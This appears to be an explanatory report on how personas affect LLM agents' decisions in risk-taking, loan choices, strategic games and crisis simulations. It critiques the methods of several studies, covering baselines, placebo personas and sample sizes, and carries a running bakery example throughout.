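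Repeated runs show how much an agent's decisions vary, but less variation doesn't mean better judgement. In Bai and colleagues' surgery department, all three runs of the same case agreed in 50% of cases when the chair had no persona, and in 85–90% when the chair was autocratic or avoidant. But the autocratic chair chose to operate now in 93% of all runs, so its runs would usually agree whatever the patient's condition. For these two personas, agreement of 81–86% would be expected by chance alone.

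A hundred runs on one loan offer measure the persona's effect on that offer only. To measure its effect on loan decisions in general, the owner needs to test many different offers, and the number of offers then matters more than the total number of runs.

### A placebo persona

The next condition uses a placebo persona, an irrelevant or invented name that replaces the original one in an otherwise identical prompt. This separates the effect of the particular name from the effect of having any adviser.

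In a constructed example, the owner runs the agent 100 times on the same loan offer under each of three prompts. In the first she gives no persona, in the second she tells the agent to advise as Jeff Bezos would, and in the third she does the same with Tobias Renwick, a name she made up.

| Condition | Runs that chose the fast plan |
|---|---|
| No persona | 30 of 100 |
| Jeff Bezos | 45 of 100 |
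| Tobias Renwick (placebo) | 40 of 100 |

A standard test for two shares divides the gap by the amount of random variation one would expect if there were no real difference:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p̄(1 − p̄)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p̄ is the share in both groups together. By convention, a z above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as significant, which happens 5% of the time when there is no difference. For Bezos against no persona, z = 0.15/0.068 ≈ 2.2, so the gap passes. For Bezos against Renwick, z = 0.05/0.070 ≈ 0.7, which is nowhere near. The owner has reasonable evidence that adding the Bezos line makes the agent bolder, but she hasn't shown that it matters whose name is in it.

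She hasn't shown that it *doesn't* matter either. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between Bezos and Renwick runs from about −9 to +19 points, so Bezos could be adding a lot. And Renwick against no persona gives z ≈ 1.5, so she can't even be sure that the placebo did anything. A hundred runs per condition are simply too few for gaps of this size. The number she needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is roughly

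n ≈ 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

in each condition. To detect a rise from 30% to 40%, that is about 350 runs per condition. To detect a rise from 40% to 45%, it is about 1,500.

If she only wants a bolder agent, the comparison with the baseline may be enough, but she needs the placebo to claim that the agent is drawing on something specific to Bezos.

There is good evidence that irrelevant details can affect a model. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models 27 sets of questions with known answers, after telling them things like "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". These details significantly lowered accuracy on between 14% and 59% of the question sets, depending on the model and the type of detail. Those figures are probably somewhat too high, because they are based on the worst result among twelve names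 or six colours each time, which will be low partly by luck. But a separate analysis of all the results found a significant drop on average. The study measured accuracy, not strategic choices, so it can't be used to estimate how much Tobias Renwick would affect a loan decision.

Even meaningless text can have an effect. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) added boilerplate to the prompts of a financial agent that already had a persona, which slightly but detectably changed how closely the agent followed the persona (p = 0.041, 15 pairs of runs). A biography of the wrong person can also work partly like the right one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gave models shuffled biographies for 15 historical figures. In one test, the shuffled biographies still had an effect for all 15, though in Qwen 3 8B only the matching ones did. This effect was on the models' internal activations,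 not on any decision.

A placebo persona with an invented name doesn't control for fame. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), models rated job applicants for leadership without being asked to play a character. When an applicant with a sparse profile had the exact name of a prominent public figure, GPT-5.6 Luna's rating rose by 0.22 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 0.28, compared with a made-up name. For GPT-5.6 Luna, a sentence saying that the applicant had once met the public figure at an airport raised the rating nearly as much. So the owner might add a second placebo, someone as famous as Bezos but with no reputation in business, such as an opera singer. If the singer makes the agent just as bold as Bezos does, fame is a better explanation than business sense.

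### Rewording without changing the meaning

If the persona causes the effect, the effect should persist when the prompt is reworded. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives a workable method for testing this, although the researchers used it on task prompts and not on personas. One model reworded each of 285 prompts without answering it. Two other models independently compared each new version with the original, which left 262 prompts. The researchers checked 50 of those themselves, found no change in meaning, and ran every new version four times.

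When a persona is reworded, the direction of its effect seems more stable than the size. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) tested three wordings of personas defined by their native language. Of 17 linguistic differences, 14 kept the same direction in all three wordings, and the other three were not significant. The sizes changed with the wording. Bai and colleagues also rewrote their surgical personas and found that the effects held, but they checked this on only ten cases with one run each.

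The owner could spread her 350 Bezos runs over five wordings, with 70 runs each, and do the same for the placebo. She should keep any behavioural anchors, such as "submit the loan application", in every version.

### Actions and explanations

A persona nearly always shows up in what the agent writes, so the agent's explanations are poor evidence that its decision changed. *The Personality Illusion* found that a persona showed reliably in self-descriptions but mostly not in sycophancy or risk-taking. Ji and colleagues found that roles raised the expert depth of answers, as rated by another model, by up to 20 percentage points of the scoring scale. An owner who reads a long, knowledgeable memo from "Bezos" will feel that the persona made a difference, even if the memo recommends what the agent would have done anyway.

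Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, show that a model can describe preferences accurately and still make choices that don't match them. They varied a simulated user's appetite for risk and had models make an unrelated choice, such as between a vivid tangerine and a muted pewter phone case. Even when the prompt said that the user had no colour preference, and the models correctly reported this, the colour they chose often changed with the user's appetite for risk. In five open models, it changed noticeably in 38–76% of the test settings. This can distort estimates of how a persona affects the decision being studied. When Ren and colleagues attached irrelevant colour labels to investment funds, the estimated effect of the risk persona changed by 25.5 percentage points.

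The bakery owner can guard against this by switching the order and the labels of the two plans between runs. She might also include a decision that the Bezos persona shouldn't affect, like the colour of the awning.

A coarse score can also hide differences between actions. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, ran small clinical agents five times on each of 50 tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 0.7, the agent placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and in all 43 its orders differed from run to run. In 22 of those, the benchmark marked every run as a failure, so its results didn't show the variation. For the bakery, a score of "applied for a loan" would treat a request for $100,000 and one for $400,000 as the same action.

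How a researcher groups the options can also make an effect look larger or smaller. In the surgery department, the chair chose to operate now in 57% of runs without a persona, 93% with the autocratic persona and 2% with the avoidant one. But in 88–100% of all decisions the department still intended to operate eventually, so the personas mostly changed the timing. Some of the effect also came from the chair following instructions, since the avoidant persona's rules told it to prefer not to operate. Bai and colleagues therefore wrote a second version that described only the chair's character and didn't mention treatment or tests. It kept 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant one. There was no placebo persona, so the results can't show how much any description of the chair would have changed the decisions.

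### ANIMASK: removing the persona from 3,846 decisions

*ANIMASK*, published in September 2026, ran the no-persona comparison on a much larger scale, with fictional characters. The researchers took 20 English short stories and 20 Chinese drama scripts that the models didn't know, and cut each one off a little past the middle. A model extracted each main character's persona, including traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals. Six models then played the characters and continued the stories without a set plot.

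Of the 40 original stories, 39 resolved their central conflict, but only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a character achieving a goal. Most often, the characters in the continuations kept their aims, avoided anything irreversible and waited.

To find out how much of this came from the personas, a judge model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) picked out 3,846 decision points, where a character made a choice with consequences. It sorted the actions into five levels of strength:

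- yield (give way)
- hold (wait or avoid acting)
- press (pursue a goal by ordinary means)
- oppose (openly refuse or challenge someone)
- cross (use force, threats, theft or deception)

The judge made three judgements at every decision point. It first read the persona and the situation, without seeing what the character had done, and named the level the persona called for, plus a neighbouring level if the persona clearly supported it. It then classified the action the character had taken. Finally, the researchers reran that one decision with the persona replaced by the sentence "You are a character in this story", and the judge classified the new action without knowing which version it came from.

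For example, Caspar Wick is stuck in a manor with his colleague Nell when the lady of the house orders them into separate rooms. Caspar's persona describes him as loyal to a companion in danger, so opposing her is the decision that fits it. With the persona, GPT-5.5 has Caspar refuse to be separated. Without it, GPT-5.5 has him walk towards the foyer as instructed and look for exits, which counts as pressing.

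Each decision point falls into one of four cells. The percentages here are for GPT-5.5:

| | Action fits the persona | Action doesn't fit the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Same level without the persona | 69% | 6% |
| Different level without the persona | 17% | 8% |

Adherence is the share of decisions that fit the persona (the whole left column, 86%). Efficacy is the share of decisions that fit the persona *and* differ from the no-persona decision (the lower-left cell, 17%). Caspar's refusal is in that cell. Decisions in the upper-left cell fit the persona, but the character would have acted at the same level without it.

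ANIMASK explains this pattern by splitting behaviour into two factors:

p(action | persona, situation) ∝ q(action) × w(action),

where q is how strongly the persona calls for the action, and w is how willing the model is to take it regardless of the persona. Suppose a model without a persona makes a threat in 10% of runs, and a persona favours the threat 8 to 1. The odds go from 1:9 to 8:9, so the character now makes the threat 47% of the time. If the model would do it in only 1% of runs, the same persona raises that to about 7%, and if it would never do it, no persona can help. These numbers are invented. The formula is useful for thinking about the results, but it isn't itself a finding, since almost any set of results could fit it with suitable values of q.

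The results by model cover the 2,824 decision points of characters who passed a check that their persona was still present:

| Model | Adherence | No-persona action fits the persona | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86% | 74% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 73% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83% | 81% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86% | 74% | 18% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80% | 72% | 16% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 84% | 74% | 16% |

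The default already fitted the persona on about three decisions in four, and by this measure the persona changed fewer than one in five. The default was too cautious for the persona on one decision in six and too forceful on one in ten.

The researchers conclude that the model limits how far a character will go. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character fell short 20% of the time, compared with 3% when it called for pressing. Part of that difference comes from the scale, because crossing a line is the top level and any miss must fall below it. When the persona called for yielding or holding, which was rare, the character did something else about a third of the time. Models seem to hold characters back, but they also push some to act when the persona would wait.

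As a check on the personas, characters answered interview questions during the story about who they were and what they would do. Their average scores ranged from 87 to 96 out of 100. But a character's trait score did not predict its efficacy, with correlations from −0.22 to +0.09 across the models. A strong correlation would be hard to find, though, because nearly all the characters scored above 90 and some made only three decisions.

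The biggest weakness for measuring efficacy is that the researchers ran each decision only once without the persona, at a temperature of 0.7. A persona that calls for pressing might have no effect, with the character pressing in 80% of runs and holding in 20% either way. Comparing one run with the persona to one without it would then give an adherence of 80% and an efficacy of 0.8 × 0.2 = 16%, which are exactly Kimi's figures.

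Kimi's personas probably did have some effect, though. Without them, its actions fitted in only 72% of cases, eight percentage points fewer than with them. This difference is a better guide to the net effect, because random variation mostly cancels out over hundreds of decisions. By the same calculation, personas improved the fit by 12 points for GPT and DeepSeek, 10 for Claude and Qwen, and only 2 for Gemini.

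The comparison can also understate the persona's effect, because the no-persona run keeps the story so far, which the character helped to create while it still had its persona. A character who has spent ten rounds defying the lady of the house may keep defying her without the persona, simply because the earlier rounds set that pattern.

All the figures also depend on the judge model. Its classifications of actions agreed with the majority of three human annotators more than the annotators agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but the annotators were the researchers themselves. On a sample that deliberately included many disagreements, efficacy was 25% according to the judge and 18% according to the humans.

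Finally, the characters were obscure and fictional, and the no-persona version removed their descriptions but kept their names. This was harmless for Caspar Wick, because no model had any information about him. For Jeff Bezos, the baseline would have to omit the name as well as the description, because the name is the part being tested.

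## Steering how much risk an agent takes

The bakery's owner has tried using Buffett's name to make her agent more careful and Bezos's to make it bolder. Boldness may not help her, since in PERIL a persona's rated risk-taking had no clear relation to winning. To find out, she first needs a way to measure how much risk the agent takes.

### Ways to measure risk-taking

The simplest test is a choice between a sure sum and a gamble with the same average payoff. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) explains the usual definitions with a choice between $50 and a coin toss for $100 or nothing. An agent that takes the $50 is risk-averse, and one that tosses the coin is risk-seeking.

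One choice like this shows only whether an agent leans toward or away from risk. To measure how far, Hartley, Hamill and colleagues (2025), in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour*, asked GPT-4o for the smallest sum it would accept instead of a gamble. Economists call this sum the certainty equivalent. An agent that would accept $40 instead of the coin toss, but not $39, is mildly risk-averse.

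Other tests let the agent choose how much risk to take. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) has it divide money among assets of low, medium and high volatility, and the main measure is the share it puts in the most volatile asset. In the Columbia Card Task, which psychologists designed for people, the agent decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards add points and bad ones subtract them. In a casino game, researchers can record the size of each bet and how long the agent keeps playing.

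They can also summarise many choices in one curvature parameter, θ. The idea is that a sum of x dollars has a subjective value of x^θ. If θ is 1, value rises in step with money and the agent cares only about averages. Below 1, each extra dollar adds less than the one before, which makes gambles less attractive. Above 1, each adds more. Here is the coin toss at two values of θ:

| | θ = 0.33 | θ = 1.40 |
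|---|---|---|
| Value of a sure $50 | 50^0.33 ≈ 3.6 | 50^1.40 ≈ 239 |
| Value of the coin toss | 0.5 × 100^0.33 ≈ 2.3 | 0.5 × 100^1.40 ≈ 315 |
| Better option | Sure $50 | Coin toss |
| Certainty equivalent | $12 | $61 |

For a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is the sum c for which c^θ = 0.5 × 100^θ. An agent with θ = 0.33 would accept as little as $12 instead of the coin toss, while one with θ = 1.40 would accept no less than $61.

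Researchers estimate θ by finding the value that best predicts an agent's choices. Some papers use r = 1 − θ instead, so a high number means caution. The estimate is only reliable if the formula fits the agent's choices well. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, fitted many such formulas to six open models' choices between two gambles. The best formula predicted 94% of one model's choices but only 60% of another's, compared with about 50% for guessing.

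### Eight descriptions of an attitude to risk

Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, estimated θ for agents in a foraging game. All the agents ran on one open model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. In each round an agent picks one of nine locations. Location 1 pays 1 point, location 2 pays 4, and so on up to 81 points at location 9. The further out the agent goes, the more likely a predator is to attack, in which case it loses 10 points. The agent knows the rewards but has to learn the danger from experience, over 120 rounds with two different predators. The fitted formula is

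value of location x = s × (x²)^θ − (1 − s) × 10^θ,

where s is the chance of escaping attack there, as estimated from the agent's experience so far.

The personas describe an attitude to risk and don't mention the game. Okada and colleagues gave each of eight texts to 50 agents. In paraphrase, with the average θ for each, they were:

| Persona text | θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe, sure option | 0.00 |
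| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean towards the safer option | 0.00 |
| The highest average payoff is best; weigh gains and losses evenly | 0.33 |
| A fair risk is worth taking if the reward justifies it; be bold only when it pays on balance | 0.57 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally, with no strong intention | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.40 |
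| Moderate risks are generally worthwhile; lean towards the bolder option | 1.43 |
| Risks are worthwhile for a larger reward; go for the bold option | 1.46 |

The researchers kept three of these for the rest of the study and called them averse (0.33), neutral (0.70) and risky (1.40). The estimate for 764 people who had played the same game was 0.739, and agents without a persona averaged 0.65. A short description can therefore move an agent's risk-taking well above or below the human average, but the wording of these texts is a poor guide to the size of the shift.

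Every agent given either of the two plainly cautious texts stayed at location 1 in every round, earning at most 1 point each time. This is action collapse, in which an agent with a persona repeats one action whatever the situation. A θ of zero fits this behaviour because every reward then has the same value, so only the chance of an attack matters.

The "averse" text is odder, because it calls for the highest average payoff, which would mean a θ of 1, rather than for caution. Agents given this text had a θ of 0.33, about half the figure for agents with no persona, so it moved their decisions in the wrong direction. In the main experiment they earned 7.7 points a round when playing alone, compared with 11.6 without a persona. The "neutral" persona made little difference. The "risky" one earned the most, 14.7 points, even though predators attacked it in 58% of rounds. This game rewards boldness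 so heavily that an agent can do well despite frequent losses, whereas a business such as a bakery could not survive losing most of its bets.

Words of degree seem to have made little difference. The text with "moderate risks" made the agent as bold as the strongest text did, and no value fell between 0.70 and 1.40. The two texts with the instruction to lean towards the bolder option have almost the same θ, so that phrase may account for most of the effect, as a behavioural anchor would.

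In a smaller pilot with ten agents per text, simple labels such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person" covered about the same range, from 0.00 to 1.35. Descriptions based on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) covered only 0.07 to 0.92.

### When a cautious agent meets a bold one

Okada and colleagues then put 800 agents into 400 pairs for another 60 rounds. Each agent predicted its partner's choice and made its own. The pair went to the midpoint of the two choices, rounded up, and shared the result.

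Paired agents moved towards each other's choices, as people do in this game. The cautious agent moved more, by 0.67 of a location on average against 0.36 for the bold one, whereas in human pairs the bolder member moved more (0.54 against 0.34). When a risky agent was paired with a risk-averse one, their average choice rose from 5.2 alone to 5.7 together, and rounding up brought the pair's choice to 5.9.

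The averse agents earned about twice as many points in such pairs as they had alone, which may be why they moved. The joint choice took them to locations they had mostly avoided, where they could learn that the rewards were worth the attacks.

The agents also responded less to each other than people do. People adjusted more when they were further from their partner, and they responded to the partner's last move. The agents' response to distance was about a fifth as strong, and their response to the last move was too small to detect. When the researchers asked how much credit or blame each agent deserved, the answer was an equal split in 74% of rounds.

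An owner who pairs a cautious agent with a bold one to get a moderate decision could therefore get one closer to the bold agent's choice. But this result comes from one model in a game that rewards boldness, and the cautious agent might concede less where boldness loses money.

### Rich and poor gamblers

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026) reports a much larger effect. GPT-4.1 played three simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. Each machine paid back double the bet on a win. The chance of winning was 50% on the first machine and 35% on the second. On the third, it started at 40% and rose by five percentage points after each loss, up to 80%. The model didn't know which machine it was playing. Each session lasted up to 50 rounds, and in each round the model could bet or stop. Each persona played 50 sessions on each machine.

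| Persona | Starting balance | Goal in the prompt | Rounds per session | Average bet | Bet as share of starting balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $10,000 | "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk." | 1.1 | $9.64 | 0.1% |
| Middle | $500 | "Achieve steady growth while managing risk." | 7.8 | $22.48 | 4.5% |
| Poor | $50 | "Take calculated risks to improve your financial situation." | 37.4 | $6.74 | 13.5% |

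The poor persona's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich persona's, and at least half of them reached the 50-round limit. The difference in the number of bets was even greater, because these figures count the decision to stop as a round with a bet of zero. The published totals imply that the rich persona placed 16 bets of $100 each in 150 sessions, while the poor persona placed about 5,600.

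Whether the poor persona looks cautious depends on the measure. Its bets were the smallest in dollars but the largest as a share of its starting balance, and it kept making them.

The cause of the difference is much less clear. Each persona had its own balance and goal, and the goals alone could explain the results. An agent told to avoid unnecessary risk has good reason not to play a slot machine, whether it has $10,000 or $50. The results would look much the same if GPT-4.1 simply followed its prompts. Dubedy instead interprets them through prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of choice, in which people facing losses take more risks than people facing gains.

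Dubedy replies that the behaviour went beyond the instructions. The poor persona's prompt mentions calculated risks, but not sessions 34 times as long or a strategy that the model itself labelled risk-seeking in about 85% of rounds. This is true, but no instruction specifies everything that follows from it. If an owner tells an agent to "save money" and it cancels her flower delivery, the instruction caused the cancellation even though it didn't mention flowers.

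On the 35% machine, each dollar bet returns 70 cents on average, so an agent taking *calculated* risks should eventually stop. The poor persona seems to have stopped voluntarily only about five times in 150 sessions, and its own estimate of the risk barely changed from the first round to the last. So it took more risk than a sensible reading of its goal would support. However, the model may have given more weight to "take risks" than to "calculated", which wouldn't show that the character's poverty had any effect.

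Questionnaire results are another reason to suspect that the personas' goals influenced how much risk they took. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that three models gave noticeably higher risk scores to wealthier investors. If wealth alone had the same effect at a slot machine, the rich persona should have taken the most risk. This doesn't settle the matter, because investing differs from gambling and answering a questionnaire differs from placing a bet.

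Dubedy acknowledges that the balances differ by a factor of 200 and proposes testing levels in between. That would help, but the goals need to vary separately too. A better experiment would pair each of the three balances with each of the three goals and with no goal, for 12 conditions. It would also include a no-persona baseline, which this study lacks. If the rich character had long sessions when told to "take calculated risks", and the poor character no longer had them without those words, the instruction would be responsible.

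### Characters without instructions

Several studies give a model a character without telling it what to do with the money. Hartley and colleagues varied the Big Five traits one at a time, using lists of adjectives at different strengths, and asked for certainty equivalents. Without a persona, GPT-4o was almost exactly risk-neutral. Greater openness made it more willing to gamble for gains (a correlation of 0.63 with the curvature parameter), as it does in people. Extraversion had a weaker effect (0.28), and the other three traits had no significant effect.

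Two things limit this result. Even the most open character became only less risk-averse for gains, never risk-seeking, much like the cautious characters in *ANIMASK*. In GPT-4-Turbo, the effect of openness reversed. Boldness rose with openness within the low levels and within the high levels, but dropped between the two groups, where the prompt switched from one set of adjectives to its opposite. A persona that makes one model bolder may therefore make another more cautious, even when both come from the same company.

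*The Personality Illusion* tested whether a persona with strong self-control, which goes with less risk-taking in people, changed how 12 models played the Columbia Card Task, a test of risk-taking. None of the three ways of writing the persona had a significant effect. The analysis pooled the models, so opposite effects in different models could have cancelled out.

Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used the activations of four small open models to study the gap between self-descriptions and decisions. They took the difference in activations between contrasting texts, such as descriptions of a thrill-seeker and of a cautious person, and added it to the model's activations while it answered a questionnaire or played one of two risk games. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues used a similar method with occupational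 roles. Differences based on character descriptions changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but changed play in none of 40. Differences based on task instructions, such as "Take maximum risks", changed play in 11 of 16 tests.

Instructions look far more effective, but some of their effect may have little to do with risk. In these games, taking more risk means choosing a larger number of cards, or of pumps on a balloon that might burst. When the researchers removed simple cues such as "choose a larger quantity", only 32% of the instructions' effect on play remained. If a loan agent reacted similarly, telling it to be bold might make it request a larger loan but also keep a larger cash reserve, which is the cautious choice.

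Descriptions of character can still affect decisions. Okada and colleagues' plain labels, which mentioned risk explicitly, worked in a model about ten times as large. But a persona that suggests an attitude to risk only through a job or a general temperament is a weak way to control how much risk an agent takes.

There seems to be no controlled study yet of how a named persona changes a model's choices between gambles. Even the tastes a model associates with a name could affect those choices. Ren and colleagues found that some models became less willing to choose the riskier of two sales regions when their persona preferred muted colours. If a model associates Buffett with plain suits and cheap breakfasts, those associations could also make it more careful, for reasons unrelated to his views on borrowing.

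### A limit or a character

Prompts are better at making a model more or less willing to take risks than at setting a specific level of risk tolerance. In Wang, Li and Chen's study, an aggressive prompt raised one model's score on a risk questionnaire from 22.7 to 44.6, and a cautious one lowered it to 15.9. But showing models up to 40 example choices in the prompt didn't help them match a target level. Retraining them on such choices did, and with the better of two retraining methods, 85–98% of their decisions matched the target.

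But the owner can state the amount herself: "Total loan repayments must never exceed 10% of monthly sales." She can also build the limit into the software that submits loan applications, so that the agent can't exceed it whatever its persona. The software limit is the safer choice for any loss that could close the shop.

The agent still has to decide how much risk to take within a limit. If 10% of sales would cover the repayments on a $200,000 loan, it could borrow $200,000, $50,000 or nothing. If she has a rule for choosing, she should write it down. Otherwise, a character can supply some judgement, but she shouldn't assume that "prudent" means only slightly more careful than usual. In the foraging game, a mild preference for safety was enough to keep every agent at location 1.

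She can find out by offering the agent the same loan at a range of interest rates, say from 4% to 20%, several times at each rate. Without a persona it might stop borrowing at around 12%, and with Buffett's name at around 9%, which would be a moderate and useful change. If it refuses the loan even at 4%, the persona has probably made it refuse everything. If it still borrows at 20%, only the limit is protecting the bakery.

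## Steering agents in games, negotiations and crisis simulations

A decision is strategic when its result also depends on the choices of someone else who is thinking about it too. A rival bakery would react to what the agent does, and so would a flour supplier negotiating next year's prices, but the bank in those loan tests doesn't.

Suppose two bakeries on the same street can each keep their prices or cut them, and both owners decide at the same time. The table shows monthly profits in thousands of dollars, with one owner's profit first and her rival's second.

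| | Rival keeps prices | Rival cuts prices |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner keeps prices** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Owner cuts prices** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the rival keeps its prices, the owner earns 5 by cutting hers and 3 by keeping them. If the rival cuts, she earns 1 by cutting and 0 by keeping. She does better by cutting either way, and so does the rival, so they both cut and earn 1 each. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In symbols, the choices a* form an equilibrium if

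uᵢ(aᵢ*, a₋ᵢ*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ*)

for every player i and every alternative aᵢ, where uᵢ is that player's payoff and a₋ᵢ* is what everyone else does. An equilibrium is stable, but it needn't be good. Both bakeries would prefer to earn 3, but either could then get 5 by cutting.

When the game repeats, an owner can retaliate the month after a rival cuts prices, and the threat of this can keep prices up. Over 15 months, each bakery earns 45 if both keep their prices and 15 if both cut them. If both owners know which month is the last, the threat doesn't work in that month because no retaliation can follow. In theory, they then have no reason to cooperate in the month before either, and so on back to the first month.

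### Twenty characters play Split or Steal

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used a game with the same payoffs, where splitting corresponds to keeping prices and stealing to cutting them. They wrote 20 personas, each with an invented Portuguese name, an age and a short background. Beatriz believes the best of people and forgives easily, while Tiago does whatever gives him the most advantage, without remorse. Four small open models each played every character at two temperatures, for a total of 160 sessions of 15 rounds. In each round, the character and an opponent run by GPT-4.1 mini exchanged a few sentences, then simultaneously chose to split or steal.

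Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. The characters mostly differed as expected. Trusting and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, and self-interested ones exploited the opponent more often. Both players split least often in the group that Leon and colleagues call "Analytical", but that group contains only two characters. One of them, André, loves risk and prefers high rewards to safety, so the label seems to fit him poorly.

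Even the self-interested characters mostly split. This may be in character, since a selfish player facing a cooperative partner who might retaliate can earn more by splitting for most of the game. The last round would be a better test of selfishness, because nobody can retaliate afterwards.

It is also unclear how much the personas affected decisions, because there was no baseline without them. Two of the models, phi4 and Ministral, split in every round of most sessions, so their kind characters may have just followed the default policy. The two Gemma models varied more. The opponent's behavior could also vary, because its prompt specified how to talk but not how to decide, so a suspicious character could have provoked some of the stealing.

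Leon and colleagues also had a model label the topics of conversation. Talk of friendship was associated with splitting, and talk of money or vengeance with stealing. Vengeance came up more often when both players stole, whereas when only one stole, the talk tended to be about money or practical circumstances. Emotional tone was not very informative because most of the talk was neutral or happy.

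These patterns don't show that friendly talk causes cooperation, because the persona affects both the conversation and the choice. A player who has just split and got nothing also has a reason to mention revenge. Agents run on Ministral often announced their decision before the opponent had chosen, which undermines the simultaneous choice. All sessions were in European Portuguese, and Leon and colleagues cite earlier work in which the prompt's language changed how much models cooperated.

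### When a persona overrides the payoffs

*When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) includes a condition without personas. In its four-player game, an industrialist chooses whether to pollute, a government whether to regulate, an activist whether to campaign, and citizens whether to pay more for green products.

In 41 of the 53 scenarios, everyone choosing the green action is an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is a tragedy of the commons, in which each player does what benefits them individually and the group suffers. In one debt crisis, for example, the industrialist earns between 9.5 and 15 by polluting and never more than 3 by producing cleanly.

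Players in a strategic game had either a short persona or only the label "Player i". They either saw the full payoff matrix or had to infer the incentives from a story. Manoranjan and Gaikwad ran every combination five times per scenario on four open models. The table shows how often players who saw the payoffs reached an equilibrium.

| Model | Green scenarios, personas | Green scenarios, no personas | Tragedy scenarios, personas | Tragedy scenarios, no personas |
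|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 93.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.2% | 50.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 97.6% | 52.7% | 0% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.6% | 16.6% | 0% | 90.0% |

The paper's main result is that over 99% of the equilibria reached with personas were green, but this figure excludes every run that ended without an equilibrium. In the tragedy scenarios, nearly all runs with personas ended that way, including any in which all four players went green.

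The right-hand columns show that when the Qwen models could see the payoffs, neither reached the tragedy equilibrium with personas, but the larger one reached it in 54 of 60 runs without them. Llama and Mistral did not reach it in any condition, so personas made no difference to that result for them.

With personas and visible payoffs, none of the tragedy runs reached the tragedy equilibrium, but none ended with all four players choosing green either. The players must have made a mixture of choices, and one activist who always campaigns would be enough to prevent the tragedy equilibrium. When the payoffs were hidden, all four players chose green in 28–58% of the tragedy runs with personas, compared with 15–27% without.

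An agent that followed the payoffs should do well in both kinds of scenario, but Qwen2.5-32B without personas reached only 16.6% of the green equilibria. Removing the personas therefore did not simply make the agents better at following incentives, and Qwen may just have become less cooperative. The prompt without a persona also added an instruction to "Choose an action based on the payoff information provided." A cleaner test would give both groups that instruction. Manoranjan and Gaikwad included a similar instruction in one of seven persona wordings, and the seven wordings produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes per scenario.

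Whether a persona should override payoffs depends on its purpose. Suppose the bakery agent is negotiating with a flour supplier and could get a discount by inventing a rival offer. If the owner has given it the persona of a scrupulously honest trader, she wants it to refuse to lie even if the discount doubles, and it has failed if a large enough discount changes its answer.

Now suppose she has agents play her supplier and her rival to forecast how they would respond to a price cut. Here she needs the agents to respond to incentives as the real businesses would. If the simulated rival keeps its prices high to be neighbourly, however much it loses, the forecast is useless and she could lose money by relying on it.

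She can test for both by keeping the persona fixed and changing the payoff, say from a 1% discount to 10% and then 50%. The honest trader's decision should stay the same, while the simulated rival's should change, ideally at about the same payoff as the real rival's would.

An override may also come from the model rather than the persona's text. The industrialist's persona describes him as preferring profitability and flexibility but worrying about scandals and regulation. In one tragedy scenario with hidden payoffs, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist still chose clean production, citing long-term sustainability and corporate responsibility, neither of which is in the persona. An owner who wants a value upheld should therefore write it into the persona rather than assume the role implies it.

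### Advisers and decision-makers in a crisis

In a crisis simulation, or wargame, players respond to an unfolding conflict. A model can either recommend a course of action as an adviser or make the decision itself. The bakery owner makes the same distinction when she decides whether her agent may submit the loan application or only write her a memo. There is little evidence on how the role alone affects a model's choices. The role does affect what researchers can measure, because someone has to interpret a memo before comparing it with an action.

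In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), human experts and models advised the US president on how to respond to a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) adapted that game and had five models answer in free text. Those five, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old.

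Shrivastava and colleagues gave each model the same prompt 20 times at a temperature of 1.0 and scored how much each pair of answers differed. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms produced an average score of 0.08 and changing the meaning produced 0.37, so they treated scores of 0.25 or higher as a sign of different content. All five models gave answers that differed in meaning.

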